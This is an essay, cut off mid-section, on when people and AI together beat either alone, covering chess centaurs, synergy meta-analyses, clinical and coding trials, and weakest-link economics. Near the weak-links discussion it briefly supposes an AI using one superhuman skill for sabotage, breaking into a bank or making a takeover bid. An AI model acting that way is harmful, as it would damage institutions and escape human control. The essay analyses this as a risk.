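People disagree about how long the centaur period in chess lasted. In a comment that avturchin reposted as *Gwern about centaurs* (2018), Gwern wrote that it was "barely a decade". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in a 2026 podcast that it lasted 15 or 20 years. He used the comparison with chess to argue that software engineers are now in a centaur phase that may be "very brief". Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'* instead reports him as saying that people could improve on chess programs 15 to 20 years ago.

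The evidence fits both figures, because they start from different dates. Centaurs last had a measured advantage over engines in 2014 or 2015, though that advantage is doubtful, and an engine finished ahead of every centaur in 2017. Counting from the León match in 1998, people added something to engines for 16 to 19 years, which is close to Amodei's figure. Counting from 2005, when engines no longer needed help to beat the best people, they did so for 9 to 12 years, which is close to Gwern's. The later start is more useful for forecasting, because people were obviously useful before then.

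If Edwards is right that people could still out-research engines in correspondence chess until about 2021, they remained useful there for some 16 years after 2005. The rules are the same as in faster games, so people probably stayed useful longer because they had more time to think. A forecaster might expect people to stay useful longer in work that allows weeks of research than in work that needs an answer within minutes.

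The centaur period seems to have been much shorter in Go. Gwern estimates that it lasted "a year at best", between AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol in 2016 and the much stronger programs of 2017. Gwern inferred this from how far ahead the programs were and from the one game AlphaGo lost to Lee, in which a strong human partner might have noticed that the program had misjudged the position. The estimate is not based on a series of centaur tournaments.

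One reader of Gwern's comment replied that nobody can generalise from games with fixed rules and no hidden information to everything people do. Gwern answered that Cowen and Kasparov had done that when centaurs were winning. The reader's objection is sound, but it applies equally to Amodei's forecast for software. Each new chess engine left the person in a centaur with less to correct because the task never changed, whereas a software engineer's task keeps changing.

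## When do people and AI together outperform the better of the two?

Chess players could find out what a person added to an engine by comparing the team's results with those of the engine playing alone. Researchers have made the same comparison for many other kinds of work, from diagnosing patients to spotting fake hotel reviews. They need scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together.

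Suppose a person answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, an AI system answers 80, and the two together answer 75. The team beats the person by 15, which is *augmentation*. There is no *synergy*, because that requires the team to beat the better of its two members, and it scores 5 below the AI. The marginal human contribution, which is the team's score minus the AI's, is −5.

If the person instead scores 80 and the AI scores 60, a team score of 75 is still 5 points short of synergy, but the marginal human contribution is now +15. The person improves on what the AI scores alone, but would do better working without it. The two measures differ only when the person working alone outperforms the AI working alone.

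### A hundred experiments with older AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, gathered 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that reported all three scores. Some had measured accuracy and others error or quality, so the researchers converted the 370 results to a common unit, Hedges' g:

g = c × (M₁ − M₂) / s

For synergy, M₁ is the team's average score, M₂ is the average score of its better member, and s is the pooled standard deviation of the two groups. The factor c, slightly below 1, corrects for exaggerated differences in small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of −0.23 puts the average team at about the 41st percentile of results for the better member alone.

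That was the average synergy. Average augmentation was 0.64, so AI usually helped people, but using only the stronger of the two, person or AI, would have been better still.

| Experiments | Average synergy (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing from fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something open-ended | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
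| Person stronger than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI stronger than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain in creative work rests on only 34 results and could be zero, though the difference between creative work and decisions is statistically significant. Which partner was stronger mattered far more. In one set of experiments, people from the same pool worked on several tasks with AI advice that was 73% accurate on every task. When they looked for fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55% right and the teams got 69%, so the AI would have done better alone. When they identified birds, people alone got 81% and the teams got 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it.

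These results are mostly out of date. Few of the experiments used generative AI, and in more than 95% of the systems the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. The average loss may already have been shrinking at the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people can supervise AI, points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 found no overall effect in either direction.

### The same result with generative AI

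Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted the numbers. By late October the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Average augmentation was 0.53 and average synergy was −0.35 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The synergy interval overlaps the earlier one, so this result isn't evidence that teams have become worse.

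Only 171 of the results, about 9%, included a score for the AI alone. The rest can show that AI helps people, but not whether the team outperforms the AI alone. Teams came closer to outperforming the better of the two when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although those studies may also have differed in other ways.

The agents may have misread some papers, though Vaccaro and colleagues checked a sample of 30 at each stage and had an agent built on a different family of models check more. They included only peer-reviewed papers, and peer review is slow, so most of the AI systems in the analysis are probably well behind those now on sale.

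### Doctors with and without AI

Individual trials show more clearly what happens inside a team. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, highlights a trial by Goh and colleagues, who randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through written cases with either their usual reference sources or those sources plus GPT-4. Graders who did not know which group had written an answer scored both the reasoning and the diagnosis.

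GPT-4 barely helped the physicians, although it did very well by itself. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this by changing how doctors and GPT-4 worked together. They customised GPT-4 to make its own diagnosis, compare it with the doctor's, and summarise where the two agreed and disagreed. Some of the 70 doctors consulted it before forming an opinion and others afterwards. In a third trial, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed three cases of joint and immune disease with or without ChatGPT-4o.

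| Participants | Model | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 physicians (Goh and colleagues) | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| 70 physicians (Everett and colleagues) | Customised GPT-4 | 75% | 85% with AI first, 82% with AI second | 87% or 90% |
| 68 medical students | ChatGPT-4o | 32.4% | 77.5% | Below 77.5% |

The physicians' scores are for reasoning, while the students' are the share of cases in which their first choice of diagnosis was right.

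In the first trial, the adjusted benefit of GPT-4 was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so even augmentation is doubtful. The second trial produced clear augmentation but no synergy. Everett and colleagues report the AI's score alone as 90% in their summary and 87% in their results, and neither differs significantly from the teams' scores. The doctors may have added nothing to the AI's score, or slightly lowered it. The doctor's first answer also seems to have influenced the AI's second opinion, which was meant to be independent.

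The students are a counterexample to the rule that a weak partner makes a strong one perform worse. They knew far less than the doctors, yet did better with the model than it did alone. They could look things up in ordinary medical sources, which may have helped them catch the model's mistakes. But there were only three cases, so a single case that happened to confuse the model would be enough to produce the result.

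Other trials found augmentation of very different sizes. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 84 physicians to use internet search alone or with a model trained on rare diseases. The model raised their accuracy by 21.4 points. Most doctors have seen few rare diseases, so the physicians in this trial had much more to learn from the AI.

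### Software developers

METR has run the best-known trials of AI in real software work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the first, in which 16 developers listed 246 tasks that needed doing on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided whether the developers could use AI on each task. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025.

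Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. People can be wrong about whether AI is helping them, which is a reason to distrust surveys on the subject.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial were 18% faster with AI (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and the 47 new developers were 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower). METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30–50% of those who joined held back tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore missed much of the work on which AI helps most, and METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger.

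In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff, who knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been, gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work.

METR has now piloted a study design in which no one has to give up AI, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the pilot compares people using one model with people using another, it doesn't measure what the people contributed.

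### How often must a person be right to overrule the AI?

When an AI gives an answer and a person decides whether to accept it, the team's accuracy is

team = a + (1 − a) × r − a × s

Suppose an AI has accuracy a, and a person corrects a share r of its wrong answers but changes a share s of its right answers to wrong ones. The person raises accuracy only if r/s is greater than a/(1 − a).

Suppose an AI diagnoses 90 of 100 patients correctly, and a doctor wrongly overrules it on 5% of those 90. The team loses 4.5 correct diagnoses, so the doctor has to correct at least five of the AI's ten mistakes for the team to outperform the AI alone. The doctor may notice a mistake but replace it with another wrong diagnosis. If the doctor's replacements are right half the time, the doctor would have to notice all ten mistakes.

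A more accurate AI is harder to improve on. The next table follows a person who always corrects 40% of the AI's wrong answers and spoils 2% of its right ones:

| AI alone | Answers corrected per 100 | Answers spoiled per 100 | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.0 | 1.6 | 86.4% |
| 90% | 4.0 | 1.8 | 92.2% |
| 95% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 95.1% |
| 99% | 0.4 | 2.0 | 97.4% |

The person is equally skilled in every row, but their marginal contribution falls from +6.4 points to −1.6, crossing zero when the AI is about 95% accurate. Real people would probably overrule the AI less often as it improved, which would limit the loss. But a better AI's remaining mistakes are likely to be harder to spot.

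The bird experiment shows how well people can correct an AI's mistakes. The AI alone got 27 of every 100 pictures wrong, while people and the AI together got 10 wrong. People must therefore have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes (63%), and more if they also changed any of its right answers to wrong ones. In the hotel-review experiment, people introduced more mistakes than they corrected.

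A person also can't correct an AI's mistake if they make the same mistake. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time and an AI 90%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong on only 2 questions in 100, so someone who always knew which of them to believe would score 98%. If the person is also wrong on every question the AI gets wrong, the best possible score is 90%, which is no better than the AI alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that human and AI judgements may overlap in this way because both rely on the same literature, data and conventional assumptions. A person with different information may therefore improve an AI's results more than a more accurate person who has read the same papers as the AI.

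### Advice and conversation

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, measured how well people choose between their own judgment and an AI's. They reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 1,621 people received an AI's answer with an explanation but could not reply to it. These people achieved only 21–38% of the gain they would have made by always knowing whether to believe themselves or the AI. On every question the AI got wrong, people who received its advice did worse than people who didn't. The consultants who chose the wrong brand because of GPT-4's advice made the same kind of mistake.

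Conversation worked better in a second set of data, in which 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while chatting with a model. People alone got 55.5% right, GPT-4o alone got 71%, and a small version of Llama 3.1 alone got 39%. Teams with either model showed synergy, scoring higher than the person or the model alone. People improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone, perhaps because explaining a problem or checking a bad answer helped them think.

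Riedl and Weidmann estimate an average benefit of 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama, but these figures measure augmentation, the improvement over the person working alone. People who were better at working out what the AI knew gained more from it, although they were no better at solving problems alone. GPT-4o got 29% of the questions wrong, which left people many errors to correct. A current model would probably leave far fewer.

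An AI system could make up for a person's poor judgement by asking for help when it needs it, but agents have been bad at this too. *ProSoftArena* (2026) tested agents in a code editor. When people could take over at any time, the success rate of the weaker model, Qwen2.5-VL, rose from 6.7% to 66.7% on one level of tasks. Results improved much less when the agents had to request help, mainly because they seldom asked.

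### Do laboratory tasks leave out what people are good for?

If people contribute mainly by supplying context, choosing goals and taking responsibility, most of these experiments wouldn't measure that contribution. When a doctor reads a written case, for example, someone else has already chosen what to record about the patient. The doctor doesn't have to notice that the patient is hiding something, decide whether living longer matters more to the patient than being comfortable, or answer to the family if the treatment fails.

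Missing context can matter a great deal. *HAS-Bench* (2026) varied how actively a user took part in an agent's work. GPT-4.1 passed 13.3% of research tasks without human interaction and 66.7% when the user was more involved. Some of this gain would disappear if the agent had the same information at the start, so it reflects the value of what the user knew more than that of having a person there.

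Studies of real workplaces include context that laboratory studies leave out. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, where 103 clinical officers treated 9,691 patients with or without help from a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Any benefit was probably modest, and failures were so rare that even a useful system had little room to reduce them.

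*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used data on software work at 718 firms from 2021 to March 2026 to compare firms that adopted AI coding agents early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. Agents increased the lines of code written by 30%, but the number of finished pieces of work did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Colleagues took longer to review the code and sent more of it back for changes. They were presumably catching real faults, so people still seem to have been adding something, although the study can't show how much worse the software would have been without their reviews.

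Both studies weaken the case that AI brings large gains as soon as it enters a workplace. They don't settle the objection, because they compare people with AI to people without it, and neither tested a clinic or a software team run by AI alone. People also chose the goals in both groups, so the comparison doesn't measure the value of that choice. Responsibility is a separate problem, because if the law requires a doctor's signature, the hospital has to employ a doctor whether or not the doctor makes the diagnosis more accurate.

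### What a forecaster can learn from the sign

If the marginal human contribution to a task is positive, an organisation that can afford both the AI system and a capable person can outperform the same system working alone. Once the contribution falls to zero, adding people no longer gives the organisation an advantage. For a contest between an AI system and human organisations, the sign of the marginal human contribution is therefore more useful than the size of the augmentation, meaning how much people improve by using AI. Augmentation can be large even when people and AI together do worse than the AI alone.

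Whether people and AI together outperform the better of the two is not a measure of how capable the AI is. People made the hotel-review system's results worse even though it was wrong more than a quarter of the time, while the chess engines of 2005 could beat anyone and still played better with a good operator. The result also depends on who the person is and how the two divide the work, so a negative result may only mean that the experimenters chose the wrong people or gave them the wrong part of the job.

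Whether adding a person helps or hurts on one step doesn't determine whether it helps or hurts on the whole job. Suppose an AI diagnoses 90% of written cases correctly, and a doctor who checks its answers lowers that to 88%. Taking the doctor off that step would raise accuracy by two percentage points. But if the hospital dismissed the doctor altogether, someone else would have to examine the patients and write the cases.

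## When does the weakest skill limit the whole?

How much a system's weakest skill matters depends on how skills combine in the job it is doing. In some jobs, one weak skill can spoil the result. Skilled diagnostic reasoning does a patient little good if the examination missed the main symptom. In other jobs, a strong skill can make up for a weak one. A shop with ugly displays can still do well if its prices are low.

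### From the average to the minimum

Suppose a job depends equally on two skills. A typical person scores 1 on each, and an AI system scores 100 on one and 1 on the other. The scores have to be on a scale like pages per hour, where 100 is a hundred times as much as 1. The z-scores in the jaggedness index wouldn't work, because they can be negative and a z-score of 2 doesn't mean twice as much skill as a z-score of 1.

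Suppose a system's two skill levels are 100 and 1. If the skills add up, its overall level is their average, 50.5. If they multiply, it is their geometric mean, the square root of 100 × 1, which is 10. The harmonic mean is 1 divided by the average of 1/100 and 1/1, or about 2. If only the worse skill counts, the overall level is the minimum, 1, no better than a typical person's. A job is a *weakest-link task* if the worst skill limits the result, as under the harmonic mean and the minimum.

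Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, uses a formula that includes all these rules as cases:

result = (w₁x₁^θ + w₂x₂^θ)^(1/θ)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the skills, w₁ and w₂ are their weights (which add up to 1), and θ determines how well a strong skill can make up for a weak one. Economists often quote the *elasticity of substitution*, σ = 1/(1 − θ), instead of θ. They call this the constant-elasticity formula because σ is the same at every level of skill.

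| Rule | θ | σ | Skills 100 and 1 | Skills 200 and 1 | Skills 100 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | Infinite | 50.5 | 100.5 | 51 |
| Geometric mean | 0 (as a limit) | 1 | 10 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.99 | 3.92 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Doubling the strong skill almost doubles the average but adds only 0.01 to the harmonic mean, while doubling the weak skill barely changes the average but almost doubles the harmonic mean. The same improvement in a model's mathematics could therefore matter a great deal in one job and hardly at all in another.

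### Mistakes that multiply

The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings became brittle in record cold and leaked, as Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts. The accident gave its name to a theory of production by the economist Michael Kremer. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, considers products that a mistake in any of several tasks can spoil. In its simplest form, the expected value of such a product is

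value = B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where B is its value if everything goes right, and each q is the chance that one task succeeds.

Because the chances of success multiply, one person's care matters more when everyone else is careful too. Raising a worker's success rate from 90% to 99% adds $90 to the expected value of a product that would be worth $1,000 if that worker succeeded, and $9,000 if it would be worth $100,000. Kremer concludes that firms will put their most careful workers together and that wages will rise steeply with skill. Similarly, an AI developer has more incentive to repair a weak skill when the model's other skills are better.

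### Why progress can look slow and then jump

Suppose a job has ten steps, and an AI system succeeds 99% of the time on nine of them and 30% of the time on the last. If failures are independent and nobody corrects them, the whole job succeeds 27% of the time. Making the nine strong steps perfect would raise this to only 30%, but raising the last step to 90% would raise it to 82%. Improving the last step would raise the average success rate across the steps only from 92% to 98%, so a benchmark that reported the average would miss most of the gain.

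A jump can also happen without one especially weak step. A system that is 80% reliable on each of the ten steps completes the job 11% of the time. At 90% reliability it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time.

While studying early electrical systems, the historian Thomas Hughes noticed that progress often stalled on a single technical or social problem, which he called a *reverse salient*. In *The Shape of AI*, Mollick applies the idea to AI companies, which concentrate on whatever is holding their systems back. For over a year, models could summarise a book well but could not turn the summary into attractive slides, because they had to build the slides by writing code. Once image generators could draw legible text, Google's NotebookLM could draw each slide as a picture. Mollick therefore recommends watching bottlenecks instead of benchmarks.

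Some bottlenecks have nothing to do with skill. If AI found promising drugs ten times as fast, companies would still have to recruit patients, give them the drug and wait for the results, and regulators would still have to review the application. Training a better model can't remove these delays, so a forecaster should record them separately from the model's weaknesses.

Firms' decisions about where to use AI can cause jumps too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps that must all succeed. A person has to check AI's work, but one check at the end is enough if AI does several steps in a row.

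Suppose three consecutive steps each take a person an hour. AI does them almost instantly, but checking takes a person half an hour, and a failure means starting again. If AI succeeds at each step half the time, a step needs two checks on average, which take an hour, so AI saves no time. Progress from 20% to 50% would therefore save no time either. If AI succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it can do all three before a single half-hour check. It gets all three right 73% of the time, so three hours of work become about 41 minutes of checking on average.

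In this model, a firm may give AI a step that people do better, because handing that step to a person would break the chain and add another check. Demirer and colleagues looked for such chains in data on how people use Anthropic's models. They found that AI does neighbouring steps together more often than expected by chance, and that a given type of step is more likely to go to AI if AI does the steps around it. This fits the theory, but the pattern may also arise because people in some jobs use AI more for everything.

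### Speeding up part of a job

Amdahl's law, named after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, applies the harmonic mean to time. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a job takes 100 hours and AI does half of it 100 times as fast. Those 50 hours shrink to half an hour, but the other 50 remain, so the job takes 50.5 hours and the overall speed-up is 1.98. This speed-up is the harmonic mean of the speed-ups for the two halves, 100 and 1.

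Once AI is much faster than people, doing more of the job saves far more time than working even faster. If AI could do 90 of the job's 100 hours of work at 100 times human speed, the job would take 10.9 hours, a speed-up of about 9. Making AI infinitely fast would raise this only to 10. But if AI could do 99 of the hours at the same speed, the job would take just under two hours, a speed-up of about 50.

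### What economists conclude about AI

Benjamin Jones reaches a similar conclusion about research. He considers a laboratory that spends a third of its fixed budget on machines and other equipment and the rest on people, roughly as American laboratories do. With θ at −1, infinitely productive machines would make research 2.25 times as fast. Amdahl's law alone would give a factor of 1.5, but the laboratory can also spend its machine budget on people instead, which multiplies progress by another 1.5. If AI could do only half of the machines' work, because laboratories still need telescopes and centrifuges, research would be 1.44 times as fast.

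Taking over human tasks has a much larger effect. If infinitely productive machines also took over 25% of what researchers do, progress would be up to 4 times as fast, and at 90% it would be up to 225 times as fast. A tenfold acceleration would require AI to take over about half of researchers' tasks, however good it was at the rest. The threshold would be easier to reach in pure mathematics or software, where almost all the work is thinking, than in particle physics.

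These figures assume that the laboratory can hire more people at the same wage, which wouldn't hold if every laboratory tried to hire more. The value of −1 is the median estimate from an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. That study varied the people on research teams, so it may not show how people combine with machines.

Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same formula to the whole American economy. If AI became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changed, GDP would be multiplied by

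(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The result depends heavily on σ:

| Tasks made infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| Half of all paid work, a third of GDP | +19% | +50% | +238% |

Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.3. Estimates of how easily firms substitute machines for workers mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and they argue that σ for individual tasks must be lower. They also point to computers, whose share of business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, although computing power grew enormously. The formula predicts that when σ is below 1, an input's share falls as it becomes abundant. Conversable Economist quotes Charles Jones as saying that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times as productive.

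The longer-term forecasts vary far more than this suggests. If machines keep improving at the rate seen across American business, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than on the existing trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Both forecasts use a σ of 0.3, so weak links delay explosive growth but don't rule it out.

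The historical rate is uncertain because Jones and Tonetti estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over. Halving that estimate cuts the minimum rate at which machines have been outpacing people from 3.6 to 0.1 percentage points a year.

Critics disagree with these forecasts for different reasons. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the dispute to how seriously economists take weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) emphasizes timing more. It predicts that automation will come sooner than Charles Jones assumes, raising growth to at least 30% a year by 2040.

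People can also adapt to a machine's weaknesses. In Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* (2026), output depends on the quality of each task multiplied together, and workers spend the time a machine saves them on the remaining tasks. Suppose a worker has ten hours for two tasks, and the quality of each equals the hours spent on it. Splitting the time evenly gives 5 × 5, or 25. If a machine does one task at quality 3, the worker can spend all ten hours on the other, which gives 3 × 10, or 30. The machine improves the whole even though it does its task less well than the worker did. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that forecasts based on the share of tasks AI can do will overstate how many people it displaces.

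All this work is about total output, but strategic advantage depends on being ahead of rivals. A 19% gain in total output equals only about nine years of ordinary 2% growth, but a company that got 19% more than its competitors from the same resources could drive them out of business.

Weak links can also help an attacker. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that they slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because breaking one link can be enough to do great damage. A single superhuman skill may therefore be enough for sabotage long before a system can replace what it destroys. For example, a system with superhuman programming skill and little else might be able to break into a bank, even though it couldn't run one. An attacker's overall capability is close to that of its strongest skill, which is the limit of the constant-elasticity formula as θ rises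 towards infinity.

### Ways round a weak skill

A system that succeeds at a step 30% of the time can keep trying if it has a reliable way to check the result. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − 0.7^k, which is 83% after five attempts and 97% after ten. With ten attempts at its weak step, the system in the ten-step example would complete the job 89% of the time instead of 27%. According to the encyclopedia entry *O-Ring Theory*, Kremer's model assumes that several low-skill workers can't replace one high-skill worker. That assumption may not hold when each attempt uses few resources and the system has a good checker.

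A poor checker limits how much a model gains from retrying. Suppose the model is right on 30% of attempts, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 20% of the wrong ones. The first accepted answer is then right only 68% of the time, and allowing more attempts doesn't help. Retrying also fails if the model makes the same mistake every time, or if it has only one chance, as in a takeover bid.

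A tool can replace a missing skill, as a chess engine does for a language model, but only if the model recognises that it needs the tool. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tested this kind of recognition in 16 models, using 223 professional problems in which the obvious approach is wrong. In one, a buyer offers to purchase a company but demands an answer within 48 hours. Models calculated what the company was worth without asking why the buyer was in a hurry, even though the hurry suggests that the price is too low. All the models could run code on every problem, but this couldn't help them if they calculated the wrong thing.

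KWBench treats each problem as a weakest-link task. Each problem usually has five mandatory requirements, and an answer that misses any of them scores zero. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, passed 61 problems. On the problems it failed, it still met about 60% of the criteria in the next tier, so its failures often looked like competent work. Maloo tested the models in April 2026 and took the best of three runs for each. There are no human scores for comparison, and newer models have since replaced the leading ones.

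Pairing models could help because they didn't all fail on the same problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 47 problems, including 21 that Opus 4.6 failed, so the two models passed 82 between them. If their successes had been unrelated, the total would have been about 95, so the models shared some weaknesses. The best eight models passed 113 problems between them, about half. Some of this gain may be luck, since running one model again would probably also add a few problems.

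Both models passed 26 problems, and exactly one passed another 56. To get all 82, someone would have to choose the right answer on each of those 56. Choosing at random would give about 54 passes in total, fewer than Opus 4.6 achieved alone. The pair would beat Opus 4.6 only if the chooser was right on more than 35 of the 56, or 63%. A company using the two models would have to choose without the list Maloo's grader had of what a good answer must contain.

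People can also do the parts of a job that a model can't. *The Shape of AI* describes a project in which GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews (detailed summaries of medical evidence) in two days, which would traditionally have taken about 12 work-years. The model couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers for unpublished data, so a person had to handle those cases. Hiring someone for such a small part of the job is cheap, but that person's speed then limits the speed of the whole job.

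A system can sometimes choose a plan that doesn't need its weak skill. NotebookLM did this by drawing slides instead of coding them, although people then couldn't edit the slides. Avoiding a weak skill is harder against an opponent, who can steer the contest towards it, as attackers did against KataGo.

### How to tell which rule applies

Benjamin Jones suggests asking whether one serious mistake ruins the whole result. If it does, θ is zero or lower. Another test is what happened when one skill or tool improved enormously. A computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics hasn't advanced nearly that fast. If two equally important inputs both start at 1 and one improves without limit, their geometric mean also grows without limit, but their harmonic mean stays below 2. The modest effect of faster calculation therefore suggests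 that economic research is closer to the harmonic mean.

An experiment can measure θ more directly by improving each skill slightly, for example by switching to a better model or giving a person more time. If the skills have equal weights, then

θ = log(e_weak / e_strong) / log(x_weak / x_strong)

where x is the level of a skill and e is the percentage by which the whole result improves when that skill improves by 1%. Suppose the skills are again 100 and 1, and improving the weak one helps ten times as much as improving the strong one. Then θ is log(10)/log(0.01), or −0.5, which lies between the geometric and harmonic means.

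If a kind of AI becomes much cheaper and its share of a firm's costs falls, other inputs are probably limiting the firm's output. This test works only while the AI does the same tasks, because taking over new ones could raise its share.

When a job has several steps, a forecaster can test each step separately and then test the whole job. In the ten-step example, multiplying the success rates predicts that 27% of jobs will succeed. If 60% succeeded, the system would have to be catching its own mistakes or working around the weak step. If only 10% succeeded, it would probably be losing information between steps, which separate tests can't detect.

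## Can current models combine their skills on long, open-ended work?

A model can do well on every step of a job and still fail the job. The *integration gap* is the difference between a model's average score on the steps and its score on whole jobs. A model that gets 80% of the steps right but finishes only 30% of the jobs acceptably has an integration gap of 50 percentage points. Some gap is inevitable because the chances of success on each step multiply. The rest comes from problems combining the steps, such as losing track of an earlier result or failing to notice that the finished work is poor.

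### Learning skills separately and together

Researchers can isolate a model's ability to combine skills by teaching it two skills separately and then giving it problems that need both. *OMEGA* (2025) did this for mathematical skills, using reinforcement learning to train the models. The models often scored above 69% on each skill alone, but even those that had mastered both mostly failed on problems that combined them.

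He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used simpler tasks that a computer can mark exactly, such as inserting an item in a list or deleting one. A combined task might give the model the list 1, 2, 3 with instructions to insert 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0, and then insert 5 at position 1. Counting positions from 0, the answer is 2, 5, 4, 3, and a mistake at any step makes the final list wrong. The researchers trained one copy of a small open model on single operations and another copy, for the same number of training steps, on whole sequences.

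| Combined task | After practice on single operations | After practice on whole sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating one operation | Marginal gain | Clear gain |
| Mixing insertions and deletions | Little or no gain | Clear gain |
| Working on separate branches, then merging the results | Near zero on larger problems | Much better, but falls sharply as problems grow |

On the branching tasks, every copy was almost perfect at the single steps, so the integration gap for the copy trained on single operations came close to its maximum of 100 points. Training on sequences also made the model about as good at single operations as training on those alone. He and colleagues attribute the difference partly to accumulated errors and partly to unfamiliar starting points, since a model that practises single operations always starts from a prepared list, while in the middle of a sequence it has to start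 from the output of its own earlier steps.

Training a model on pairs of linked problems can help it solve longer chains. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing problems in pairs, so that a model needed the first answer to solve the second, and used the pairs for reinforcement learning. Accuracy on chains of three problems rose from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 70% to 80% for one with 14 billion.

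It is less clear whether a model can learn to combine skills without any examples. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts worked only if the model had already seen two-part examples. Without those examples, the training achieved nothing, even though the model had every skill the chains required. But in an earlier experiment, Yuan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach a model to nest text operations it already knew. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen approaches that sometimes succeed, so the results may differ because Yuan's model occasionally found a right combination by chance and the model in *Select and Improve* never did.

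Practicing skills separately still seems to help prepare models to combine them. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a small Llama model that first learned the separate skills and then trained on combined tasks with reinforcement learning got 37% of unfamiliar combinations right. A copy that had only studied worked examples of combined tasks got 10%. The two models differed in both what they learned first and the type of training they received, so it's unclear from this comparison which mattered more.

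Most of these models are tiny by current standards, so the percentages don't show what a leading model can do. But the experiments suggest that combining skills is a separate skill, which developers can train by rewarding finished work if they have a reliable way to grade it.

### Moving the joining into software

A developer can also use software to combine some of a model's skills. A *harness* is the program around a model that runs its tools and determines what it reads at each step. Most harnesses show the model everything it has done so far, and this record becomes longer and stranger than anything the model was trained on.

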